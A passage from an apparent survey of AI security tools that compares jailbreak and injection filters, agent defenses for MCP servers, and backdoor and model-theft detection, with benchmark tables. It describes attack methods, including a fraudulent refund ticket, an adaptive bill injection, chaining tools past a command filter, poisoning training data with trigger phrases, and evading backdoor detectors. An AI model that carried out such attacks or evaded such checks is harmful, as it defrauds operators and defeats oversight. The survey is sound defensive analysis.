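| GradientCuff | 14.8% | 64% |
| WildGuard, on requests | 14.3% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner, on requests | 13.5% | 92% |

The best filter cut the attacks' average success rate by a little under half, but it was also among the slowest and used the most memory. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in a request, raised the average success rate, mainly because one attack succeeded 89 percent of the time with it and 23 percent without it.

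The averages don't show how many attacks got past a filter that the model then refused. Llama Guard let through 70 percent of the attacks when it checked requests, but the model refused most of those. Attacks would succeed much more often if the same filter were in front of a less cautious model. Prompt Guard blocked all 1,000 jailbreaks that people had written and shared online, but let through more than 90 percent of several other kinds of jailbreak.

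Filters that blocked more attacks often also blocked more harmless requests. One version of SelfDefend, which asks a language model to pick out the harmful part of a request, flagged 22 percent of the harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The researchers also tried 203 prompt injections on the filters that use language models. None made a filter abandon its task, but the filters' ability to detect injections was "modest at best". One likely reason is that a jailbreak filter detects harmful subjects, such as weapons, and an injection needn't mention any. For example, an instruction to approve a refund is harmful only if it comes from someone with no right to give it.

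These results are for early versions of Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, and Meta has since released newer ones.

### Measurements from 2026

Chang and colleagues tested more recent filters on over 1,400 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Filter | Jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 72% | 0.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 54% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 40% | 2.2% |
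| GuardrailAgent | 94% | 1.6% |

GuardrailAgent is the researchers' own filter, so they had a reason to choose tests that favored it. The comparison also puts OpenAI Moderation at a disadvantage, because it is designed to detect harmful content rather than jailbreak techniques. The detection rates are for attacks on one older model, ChatGLM3-6B, though results for two other models were similar.

The filters missed different attacks. Prompt Guard caught every attack based on one well-known role-play script but none of the encoded requests. Llama Guard 4 caught every encoded request but only about half of the role-play attacks. Using both would catch more attacks but also produce more false positives.

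The low false-positive rates are probably due largely to the harmless prompts, most of which came from ChatGPT. Oblakov and colleagues wrote harmless Russian prompts on the same subjects as harmful ones, such as the history of fascism. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 7 percent of these, 70 times the rate in the other test. It wrongly flagged 24 percent when the researchers altered the spelling, capitals or layout of the text. An attacker might make such changes to hide a request, but ordinary users also make them by accident. The researchers' own filter wrongly flagged 26 percent of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

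The choice of attacks matters just as much. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) ran three open filters on 13 public datasets and weighted each dataset equally.

| Filter | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 10% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 7% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 6% | 49% |

Four of the datasets consist of indirect injections, which may explain part of the high miss rates. By contrast, *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 filters, found that PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6 percent of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1 percent of safe ones. The ShieldGemma filters and Llama Guard 2 had far more false positives than misses, the opposite of the three filters in the table.

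### Few independent tests of commercial filters

Palit and Woods, at the University of Edinburgh, identified 13 products. Nine were commercial, and only four of those offered a free trial. The researchers managed to test three commercial filters and four free ones, using 379 malicious and 121 harmless prompts. The table shows the three commercial filters, LLM Guard, and GPT-3.5 Turbo instructed to classify each prompt.

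| Filter | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50% | 5.7% | 0.07 |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 36% | 6.6% | 0.35 |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30% | 8.2% | 0.25 |
| LLM Guard | 60% | 12.3% | 1.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 43.8% | 0.35 |

The test used only 121 harmless prompts, so the gap between Lakera's and Microsoft's false-positive rates is a single prompt. The results also depended on how much text each filter received. When the researchers added the application's own instructions to each prompt, Lakera Guard caught 71 percent of attacks but wrongly flagged 14 percent of harmless prompts, and LLM Guard's false-positive rate tripled to 36 percent. A team should therefore test a filter with exactly the text it will receive in use.

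The 13 filters were 2024 products, and their makers have had two years to improve them. Amazon's and Google's filters were not included.

*BELLS-O* (2026) is a larger test that covers 33 systems from 17 developers, and none of its authors work for a filter vendor. Its predecessor, *BELLS*, found that general language models did better than commercial filters when researchers asked them whether a request was harmful. The risk of this approach is blocking legitimate users, and GPT-3.5 would have blocked almost half of them in the Edinburgh test. Newer general models may be much better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, but they usually cost more to run than a small filter.

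Most other published figures come from companies that sell filters. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's report on its own product, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) criticize some competitors for adjusting the filter separately for each dataset, which no customer could do with live traffic, and some for not disclosing the setting they used.

A high score can also mean little on its own. Vendors often report F1, which combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. About 73 percent of the prompts in Goehausen and Sousa's collection are attacks, so a filter that blocked every prompt would score 84 percent on F1. Their own filter scored about 98.6 percent.

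### The threshold trade-off

Many filters give each request a score and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate requests. Akinrele and Gowda measured this for a small classifier they had trained, using harmful requests and ordinary instructions from collections it had not seen before. For an application that receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, their results would mean:

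| False-positive rate | Legitimate requests blocked per day | Harmful requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | about 34 of 100 |
| 5% | 4,995 | about 52 of 100 |
| 10% | 9,990 | about 59 of 100 |

Moving from 1 to 5 percent would block more than 200 extra legitimate requests for each extra harmful one. That might be worthwhile if a single successful attack could empty a bank account, but not if it would only produce rude text.

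By the same calculation, Llama Guard 4 would block about 100 legitimate requests a day and OpenAI Moderation about 2,200, at the rates Chang and colleagues measured. Longer conversations are more likely to be affected. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of messages at random, almost 10 percent of ten-message conversations will have at least one wrongly blocked message.

Goehausen and Sousa use 1 percent as a practical limit because operators report that people start to ignore or bypass the filter above roughly that level. But an application can send uncertain cases to a slower judge or an employee instead of blocking them, which allows a lower threshold for the first check.

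### Why fixed tests overstate protection

A fixed test measures how a filter handles attacks already collected, some of which may have been in its training data. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 27 percent of their Russian injection test overlapped with their own filter's training data, on which the filter caught 99.9 percent of attacks. Palit and Woods suspect a similar overlap with a popular public dataset, on which every filter they tested had better accuracy or fewer false positives.

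Filters can do much worse on unfamiliar prompts, even when nobody is trying to defeat them. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Akinrele and Gowda's classifier caught 74 percent of attacks from the same sources as its training data, but only 34 percent of harmful requests from sources not used in training.

Attackers can also keep trying, and as in red-teaming tests, repetition raises their odds. A filter that catches 95 percent of attempts will probably let through at least one of 50. Real attackers can do better than chance by learning from each refusal something about what the filter blocks. They can also download an open filter and practice on it in private.

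One of the nine attacks Wang and colleagues tested adjusts its messages over several turns. It succeeded 91 percent of the time against the unprotected model, and more than 90 percent of the time with 11 of the 13 filter setups. GuardReasoner, which had the best average across all nine attacks, barely affected it. The target was a small model from 2024, so the same attack may do worse against current models.

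Filter makers seldom test their filters against attacks that adapt to them. Oblakov and colleagues say they did not run such tests. Chang and colleagues tried two kinds of adaptive attack on their filter, and it held up well. However, designers who test their own filter may not look as hard for weaknesses as an outsider trying to get past it.

### Attackers' costs and defenders' logs

Proponents of filters reply that an imperfect filter can still be useful. If it cuts an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 10 percent to 1 percent, the attacker will need an average of 100 attempts instead of 10, and the operator can notice the failures and suspend the account. This argument is strongest where attackers need an account that is hard to replace, and weakest where they can perfect an attack elsewhere and use it once.

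Operators can also use logs to find what a filter misses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. Over the next three months, a monitoring system found threats that got past the filter. The researchers selected six for further training: three new jailbreak techniques and three subjects the filter had not previously covered, such as help with gambling.

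Feedback can quickly improve a filter's defense against repeated attacks. When GuardrailAgent's output check catches a jailbreak that its input check missed, the system stores the prompt to compare with later ones. The input check started with no stored examples and caught 3 percent of jailbreaks. After about 90 attacks, it caught 80 percent. It improved fastest on fixed scripts and was less effective against attacks whose wording varies widely.

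Privacy rules can limit this benefit. Faulkner and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, point out that some contracts forbid staff to read customers' requests, so the operator knows what the filter decided but not whether it was right. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 ten labeled examples and asked it to judge whether each of a filter's decisions was correct. For Granite Guardian, GPT-5.4 judged correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for simply assuming that the filter was always right. The method was less reliable for Qwen3Guard, where it beat that assumption on only six of the 13 datasets. It can't be used at all if the contract also forbids other models to read the requests.

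## What covers AI agents?

Vendors and researchers offer tools for every stage of an agent's work, but there is little evidence that most of them work. In a 2026 benchmark, defenses that look for malicious text often missed attacks or removed text that the agent needed. Designs that limit what an agent can do resisted attacks better, though some left the agent unable to do much of its job. Systems of several agents remain largely untested.

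### What changes when a model can act

When a model can act, a successful injection can trigger an email, a payment or a file deletion before anyone reviews it. An attack can also outlast the conversation. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory file, which the agent reads again in a later session. Deleting the original message doesn't remove the copy in memory.

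Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as one that looks up an order. It gives the agent each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs the tool accepts. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, so an attacker who controls a description can influence the agent before it calls any tool. The directory PulseMCP listed more than 20,000 third-party servers by mid-2026. MCP leaves most security to each server, and even its system for checking who may connect is optional.

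### One support ticket

Suppose the online shop's assistant can now answer support tickets and pay refunds. A fraudster finds an order number on a discarded parcel and sends a ticket that reports a broken lamp, gives the order number and ends with "Refund account updated: 4471".

| Stage | What happens | What could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | An employee connects the agent to help-desk and payment servers | Discovery tool, connector scanner |
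| Reading | The agent reads the ticket | Runtime filter |
| Lookup | The agent opens the customer's record | Limits on the agent's credentials |
| Decision | The agent proposes a refund to account 4471 | Automatic rule or human approval |
| Execution | The payment server sends the money | Sandbox, spending limit |
| Memory | The agent saves 4471 for this customer's future refunds | Check on what enters memory |
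| Afterward | The real customer complains and staff investigate | Logs |

A filter will probably pass the ticket, because it contains no command and looks like many genuine tickets. The agent's credentials are also valid, since paying refunds is its job. The shop's best chance of stopping the fraud is a rule at the decision stage that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order. Without that rule, the saved note could lead the agent to send the customer's next refund to the fraudster as well.

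### Discovery and connector scanning

Discovery tools look for agents that a company's security team may not know about. ForceAI Security and Lumia Security sell these tools, according to their entries in OWASP's solutions directory. Other tools, such as Pensar and SplxAI's Agentic Radar, examine the code of agents that a company builds itself (OWASP, 2025).

Connector scanners check MCP servers for malicious descriptions or flawed code. Free ones include Cisco's MCP Scanner and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, while MCPScan.ai sells a hosted service. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran several scanners on the code of 100 servers, then tried to reproduce each reported flaw on an isolated computer.

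| Scanner | Flaws reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, a general code scanner | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own tool, had the fewest false alarms per real flaw but missed 43 confirmed flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found. Cisco's scanner was at a disadvantage because the study looked for exploitable flaws in servers whose makers meant no harm, while the mode the researchers used checks whether a tool's code matches its description.

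Some flaws appear only when an agent combines tools. In one example, a server has one tool that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, and another that writes files. An attacker gets the agent to write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file. The command tool checks only the command it receives, which looks harmless. SCAN-MCP reported 20 such combinations, and the researchers confirmed 19. In all 19, the attack failed when the researchers used the final tool alone. Semgrep, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner reported none, because they examined each tool separately.

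To study deliberate tampering, King and colleagues modified 31 real servers and recorded what agents did with them. Cisco's scanner, using only its offline rules, caught 15.9 percent of the successful attacks, with a false-positive rate of 16.3 percent. Its rules match particular phrases, so rewording a malicious description often avoided detection. Of the 82 malicious modifications, 52 changed only the server's behavior, so no scanner of descriptions could have found them. The scanner can also use a language model, which this test left out. The false-positive rate may overstate the scanner's errors, because it counts alarms about tampered servers whose attack didn't run in that session.

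A server can also change its tool descriptions after a user has approved them, which is called a rug pull. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a scanner called Corvus that requests the list of tools, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, then requests the list again. It raises an alarm if the definitions have changed without notice. It won't catch a server that waits a week before making changes. MCP-Scan, from Invariant Labs, lets users "pin" trusted tools so that later changes are easier to notice.

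### Identities and permission for each action

Identity tools give each agent its own credentials instead of an employee's password. Okta, which sells such tools, lists functions that include registering agents, recording whom an agent acts for and controlling access to each tool. Veza sells a product that grants agents access for a set time. These products limit the damage if an agent goes wrong, but they can't determine whether a permitted action, such as issuing a refund, is correct.

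Gateways check an agent's requests before they reach a server. Lasso Security's MCP-Gateway enforces rules on which tools an agent may use, and EQTY Lab's MCP Guardian adds approval steps and an audit trail. Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open source in April 2026, according to AGAT Software, a vendor in the same field. Microsoft mapped the toolkit to OWASP's ten agentic risks.

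Companies can also require an employee to approve important actions. This would catch the false refund only if the employee compared the account with the order. OWASP advises testers to try wearing down or rushing the approver.

### Sandboxes and logs

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. It can stop an agent from deleting files on an employee's laptop, but not from paying a fraudster through an approved payment server. Many companies now run MCP servers in containers, a common type of sandbox, and Stacklok's ToolHive helps set them up and manage them securely. King and colleagues warn that capable agents may escape a container through bad settings, excessive privileges or software flaws.

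Logs help staff work out what happened, and some tools search them for attacks. When King and colleagues applied the default rules of Falco, a free monitor for Linux computers, to their recorded sessions, the rules flagged every session, harmless or malicious. The rules treat starting a command shell or writing a hidden temporary file as suspicious, but the agent in the test, Anthropic's command-line tool, does both in normal use. On the tampered servers, a detector that the researchers trained on similar sessions caught 92 percent of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 3.8 percent. It examines a session only after the session ends, so it could not have stopped the refund.

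### OWASP's four layers for testing

OWASP divides penetration tests of agents, in which testers attack a system as an intruder would, into four layers. It doesn't assign tools to the layers, so the last column is a rough match based on what each tool does.

| Layer | What testers try | Tools that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Injecting prompts, changing the agent's goal | garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo, F5 AI Red Team |
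| Tool execution | Making forbidden calls, altering the inputs to a tool | AI-Infra-Guard, SCAN-MCP, Corvus |
| Infrastructure | Finding exposed credentials, altering logs | Mostly ordinary security tools |
| Communication between agents | Altering messages, impersonating another agent | Few ready-made tools |

OWASP recommends testing the tool layer without the model. For the shop, a tester would send the payment gateway a refund request with the wrong account and see whether the gateway rejects it. If the only protection is a sentence in the model's instructions, the request will go through, and so might one caused by a successful injection.

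Defenses are unevenly spread too. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 defenses for MCP with 49 attacks. Eleven address malicious tool descriptions, but only one, MindGuard, addresses poisoned memory, and none addresses poisoned messages between agents. These counts are based on what each defense is in a position to stop, not on test results.

### A benchmark of ten defenses

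*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on agents that handle banking, Slack messages and travel bookings. It paired 57 ordinary tasks with harmful goals, such as sending money to an attacker, to make 389 attack cases.

Each defense was tested against a fixed, handwritten injection and an adaptive one. For the adaptive attack, a language model wrote an injection, received a count of how many times it had succeeded, and tried again, for six rounds. The attacking model had no access to the agent's internals and was not told which defense was in use. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

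| Defense | Approach | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| Reminder | Warns the model | 68% | 39% | 40% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 60% | 52% | 47% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Filters text | 63% | 54% | 49% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| Protect AI's classifier | Filters text | 47% | 7% | 15% |
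| DataFilter | Filters text | 65% | 13% | 33% |
| Progent | Limits actions | 63% | 8% | 8% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | 49% | 3% | 6% |
| CaMeL | Limits actions | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| ROPE | Limits actions | 60% | 6% | 4% |

A fixed test can make PIGuard look more effective than it is. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The fixed attack adds a message to the bill that orders the AI assistant to send money first. PIGuard removes almost all of that message, and the attack fails. The adaptive attack rewrites the bill to list a small "verification fee" and a new account for payment. PIGuard detects no instructions, and the agent pays the attacker.

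The defenses that limit actions did best, but some of the researchers who ran the benchmark also created ROPE, one of the defenses tested. They ran the benchmark only once, so small differences mean little. On a second set of tasks, involving coding, shopping and daily errands, Progent cut the share that agents completed from 47 percent to 7 percent, while ROPE cut it only to 43 percent. The researchers left CaMeL out of that test because it needs extensive rules for each application. An earlier study found that agents using CaMeL completed none of those tasks.

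The choice of model mattered more than most of the defenses. With no defense, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70 percent of the original tasks, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 1.8 percent of the time. Switching to a more resistant model may help a team more than adding a filter, though someone may later find an attack that works on the new model.

The wording of the user's request also affected how often the adaptive attack succeeded. With PIGuard in place, it succeeded in 17 percent of cases when the user spelled out the whole task, but in 54 percent when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The 54 percent figure is based on only 24 cases, so its exact value is uncertain.

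### Detecting bad text or limiting actions

Designs that limit an agent's actions don't have to recognize an attack. CaMeL, for example, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, such as "find the order, then refund it". The other extracts facts from the ticket but can't use tools. Before each action, CaMeL checks where every value came from, so the shop could forbid refunds to an account number taken from a ticket.

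ROPE also blocks sensitive values that come from untrusted text. Progent instead uses the user's request to list the actions the agent may take, and updates the list as the agent works.

Limits are harder to set when the user wants the agent to rely on an outside document. To pay a bill, the agent needs an account number, and often the bill is the only source. A rule strict enough to stop forged bills also blocks genuine ones. The shop has less trouble because its order records already show which card to refund.

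Attackers can exploit this by leaving the user's task in place and changing a detail within it. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon built 90 test cases of this kind for *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026). Restricting which tools the agent may use only lowered the attacks' success rate from 17 to 15.4 percent, because the attacks generally used tools the task required. A defense that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's goal to 2.4 percent, but attacks that altered the information the agent was working from still succeeded about 10 percent of the time. Restricting tools is therefore not enough to protect payments, which also need checks on the recipient and the amount.

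A single detector is even weaker if it checks only the topic of a request. The consultancy Milliman built an agent that relied on one topic filter, and the security company DeepKeep got past that filter in nearly every category of OWASP's list of agentic risks.

Results also vary with the benchmark and the scoring method. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, Spotlighting cut unsafe actions from 82.5 percent to 18.3 percent, although it had barely helped GPT-4o-mini in the tests by Ma and colleagues. In *INFUSE* (2026), when there was no attack, a language model judged that GPT-4o-mini had completed 77.5 percent of tasks, while automated checks of the results put the figure at 37.5 percent.

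Some scores are wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring program that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even for something harmless. The program reported a success rate of 21.7 percent when the true rate was 1.2 percent.

### Frameworks and providers' platforms

A connector scanner can check an MCP server no matter which company's agent uses it. But agents also have built-in tools for reading files, browsing the web and running commands, and these don't go through an MCP server. There was no MCP server to scan in 51 percent of the sessions that King and colleagues recorded.

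Tools that monitor an agent's behavior depend more on how the agent's developers built it. King and colleagues tried four detectors on a simple agent that used a Mistral model. They had trained three on sessions from Anthropic's command-line agent. The fourth was a general language model given two example sessions for each type of attack. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one detector scored only 0.66. It had learned to rely on temporary files, which the original agent always created and the new one often didn't. The other three scored between 0.84 and nearly 1. The study didn't cover agents inside desktop applications and code editors, which the researchers left for future work. MCP Defender does monitor agents in several such programs, including Cursor and VS Code.

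Designs such as CaMeL have to be built into the agent. A team that writes its own agent can add one, but a customer who uses a provider's finished agent can usually only use the permission settings the provider offers. Ma and colleagues ran every model in their own test environment, so their results don't show how well those settings work.

### Systems of several agents

One agent can pass an attack to another. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads tickets and another that pays refunds. The first might summarize the fraudulent ticket as "customer's refund account is 4471". The second agent trusts the first, and nothing in the summary shows that the number came from an untrusted source. A defense that tracks where values come from would have to pass that information from the first agent to the second.

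None of the larger studies covers this situation. King and colleagues examined one agent in one session at a time, so they didn't test whether a detector could connect a false memory saved on Monday with a payment on Friday. Zha and colleagues looked for dangerous combinations of tools only within a single server, though an agent may be connected to several. Until such tests exist, a team with several agents can follow OWASP's advice and run its own by taking control of one agent and checking whether it can get another to do something it shouldn't.

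## Why are poisoning, model theft and privacy leaks harder to cover?

File scanners and prompt filters examine something an attacker has supplied, but poisoning, model theft and privacy leaks often leave nothing so easy to recognize. A poisoned model is a set of numbers, just as a clean one is. A thief's queries can look like a customer's, and a model can reveal private data in an ordinary answer. Most of the tools for these threats are research code, and several can be used only by whoever trained the model.

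### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents for large and small models. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, including 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

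The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Fine-tuning also needed hardly any more or fewer poisoned examples when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. So an online shop can't rely on a large volume of honest emails to dilute a fraudster's. But the researchers wrote both the requests and the harmful answers in their poisoned examples, whereas the fraudster controls only the emails.

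Gibberish is also a simple behavior to teach. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do before release. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More harmful backdoors are possible, though. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

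### Why a clean file can hold a backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's code from backdoors, which are learned behavior stored in its weights.

Suppose a simple refund model adds up a number for each word in an email and approves the refund if the total is above zero. "Broken" might count for 2 and "again" for −1. If an attacker gives "heron" a value of 50, any email that mentions a heron gets a refund. File scanners look for instructions a computer could run, so they wouldn't flag the 50. An engineer could find it by reading the word list, but in a large language model the same behavior may be spread over millions of weights, none of which has an obvious meaning.

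### Searching for the trigger

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a program called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually after studying other models known to be clean or poisoned. It is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion works backward from the output. For an image classifier with ten classes, the software might search, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the model put any picture in that class. If nine classes need a large patch and the tenth needs only a few pixels, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably the program's most successful approach, though it takes far more computing.

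Language models make the search much larger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² different five-token triggers, and the attacker's chosen output could be almost anything. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by using the tendency of poisoned models to memorize the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner has four steps:

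1. **Leak training examples.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce parts of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. **Collect fragments.** It picks out pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. **Score the fragments.** It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and unlike the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
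4. **Test the best ten.** If any of them changes the model's responses enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

These results are promising, but the 41 models all had the same trigger and the same sentence. The last step also used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that approves fraudulent refunds might need a third. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

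### Looking for unusual activity inside a model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that doesn't depend on memorized examples. An engineer takes a second model, believed to be clean, and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity (the numbers that pass between its layers) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns the normal behavior but sees no examples of the hidden behavior. The engineer then runs both models on a wide range of prompts and reads the prompts on which they differ most.

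In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The method ranked prompts related to the trigger well above most others, scoring 0.78, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scored 0.18. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, like those in Microsoft's test, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random ranking. The researchers also tried training a backdoor to evade the method, but hiding the backdoor made it less effective.

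The engineer gets a list of suspicious prompts rather than a verdict, and the list helps only if the test prompts include something close to the trigger. The researchers specified a few such groups of prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. For one of their own backdoors, only one of 512 sampled outputs gave the kind of clue Microsoft's scanner relies on, so the two methods may find different backdoors.

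Detection is much easier for someone who already knows the trigger. TrojAI researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell triggered prompts from normal ones by a model's internal activity. The median score was 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports near-perfect separation with known triggers. A company that downloads a model doesn't know the trigger. But according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes trained on general examples, without the trigger, have also scored above 0.99 on models built for such experiments. A probe might therefore detect a backdoor when it activates, even if nobody found it beforehand.

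### How backdoors escape detection

Every backdoor detector relies on an assumption about how backdoors work, and an attacker can choose a backdoor that doesn't fit it. In one TrojAI round, four teams' detectors had perfect scores on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95 percent of the time. Reese and colleagues then tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the score fell to roughly the level of guessing. A less reliable backdoor is still useful to an attacker who can send the trigger many times.

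*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure with BEAT, a detector that needs only a model's responses. BEAT failed on six models because their backdoors worked in a way it wasn't designed to detect. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) created backdoors by changing a small number of weights after training, a method that may leave few poisoned examples for Microsoft's scanner to extract.

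The newest work, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), describes a test that looks for a backdoor's trigger in a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small language models, the test's top candidate was part of the trigger. But an attacker who knew how the test ranks words could evade it too, by training the model so that another word came first.

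Detectors also raise false alarms. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these trojans too, so a detector that flags one may have found a real weakness even though nobody planted it.

Palo Alto Networks already advertises a scanner that it says detects backdoors, supports more than 35 model formats and responds in under 200 milliseconds. A large language model couldn't generate 510 passages in that time, so the scanner must use a different kind of check or look up earlier results. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage detection method for models modified with LoRA, a technique that stores fine-tuning changes in a small add-on file. No independent test of either seems to exist.

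### Copying a model through its answers

In the earlier three-pixel example, a few queries can reveal a simple model's weights. An attacker can use those weights and any one score to work out the remaining number in the formula, and so copy the model exactly with four queries.

Large networks have too many weights for attackers to recover them all exactly, so attackers usually train an imitation on the model's answers. They can sometimes recover part of the model exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

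IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes extraction attacks, so a model's owner can measure how many queries it takes to build a good imitation. That doesn't prevent the attack. The owner has four main ways to make copying slower or easier to prove:

- **Less detailed answers.** A service that returns only "approve" or "refuse" reveals less per query than one that returns a score. Some customers need the score, however.
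- **Rate limits.** If an imitation takes 50,000 queries and each account may send 1,000 a day, one account needs 50 days. Fifty accounts need one day, so the limit is only as strong as the checks on who can open an account.
- **Query monitoring.** PRADA, a research system that Juuti and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for unusual patterns in the differences between a customer's queries. It detected every extraction attack known at the time without a false alarm. But an attacker who sends real customer emails, spread over many accounts, may produce no unusual pattern.
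- **Watermarks.** An owner can train a model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, then check whether a suspected copy gives them too. This may prove copying but can't stop it, and an imitation trained on other inputs may never learn the odd answers.

A watermark of this kind is technically a backdoor that the owner planted. Microsoft says its scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their models. A scanner that did find them would need a way to distinguish them from an attacker's triggers.

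HiddenLayer says its platform doesn't need access to a customer's models or private data to protect against theft of intellectual property. A product without access to the model has to work mainly from the model's inputs and outputs, so it has the same difficulty with queries that look normal.

### Stealing the weights

Ordinary security works much better against theft of the file itself. The owner can encrypt the weights, limit which staff and programs may read them, and log every access. The file's size also makes it harder to steal. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, about as much as five million short email replies. A server that normally sends only replies doesn't need to send that much, so a cap on outgoing data can stop or slow the theft.

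A cap is less useful for a LoRA file, which may be only tens of megabytes. If the shop fine-tuned a public model with LoRA, the file contains everything it added. Access controls on the shop's own server don't help if an employee with permission copies the weights, or if the shop has already given the file to a supplier with weaker security.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

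Membership inference relies on the fact that models often do better on examples they trained on. Suppose a clinic trains a model to predict diagnoses, and someone wants to know whether Anna's record was in the training data. The model gives her correct diagnosis a probability of 98 percent. That isn't enough, because hers may simply be an easy case. The attacker therefore trains four similar models without her record:

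| Record | Clinic's model | Four models trained without the record | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 98% | 71%, 66%, 74%, 69% | Probably in the training data |
| Ben | 98% | 97%, 99%, 98%, 98% | No evidence either way |

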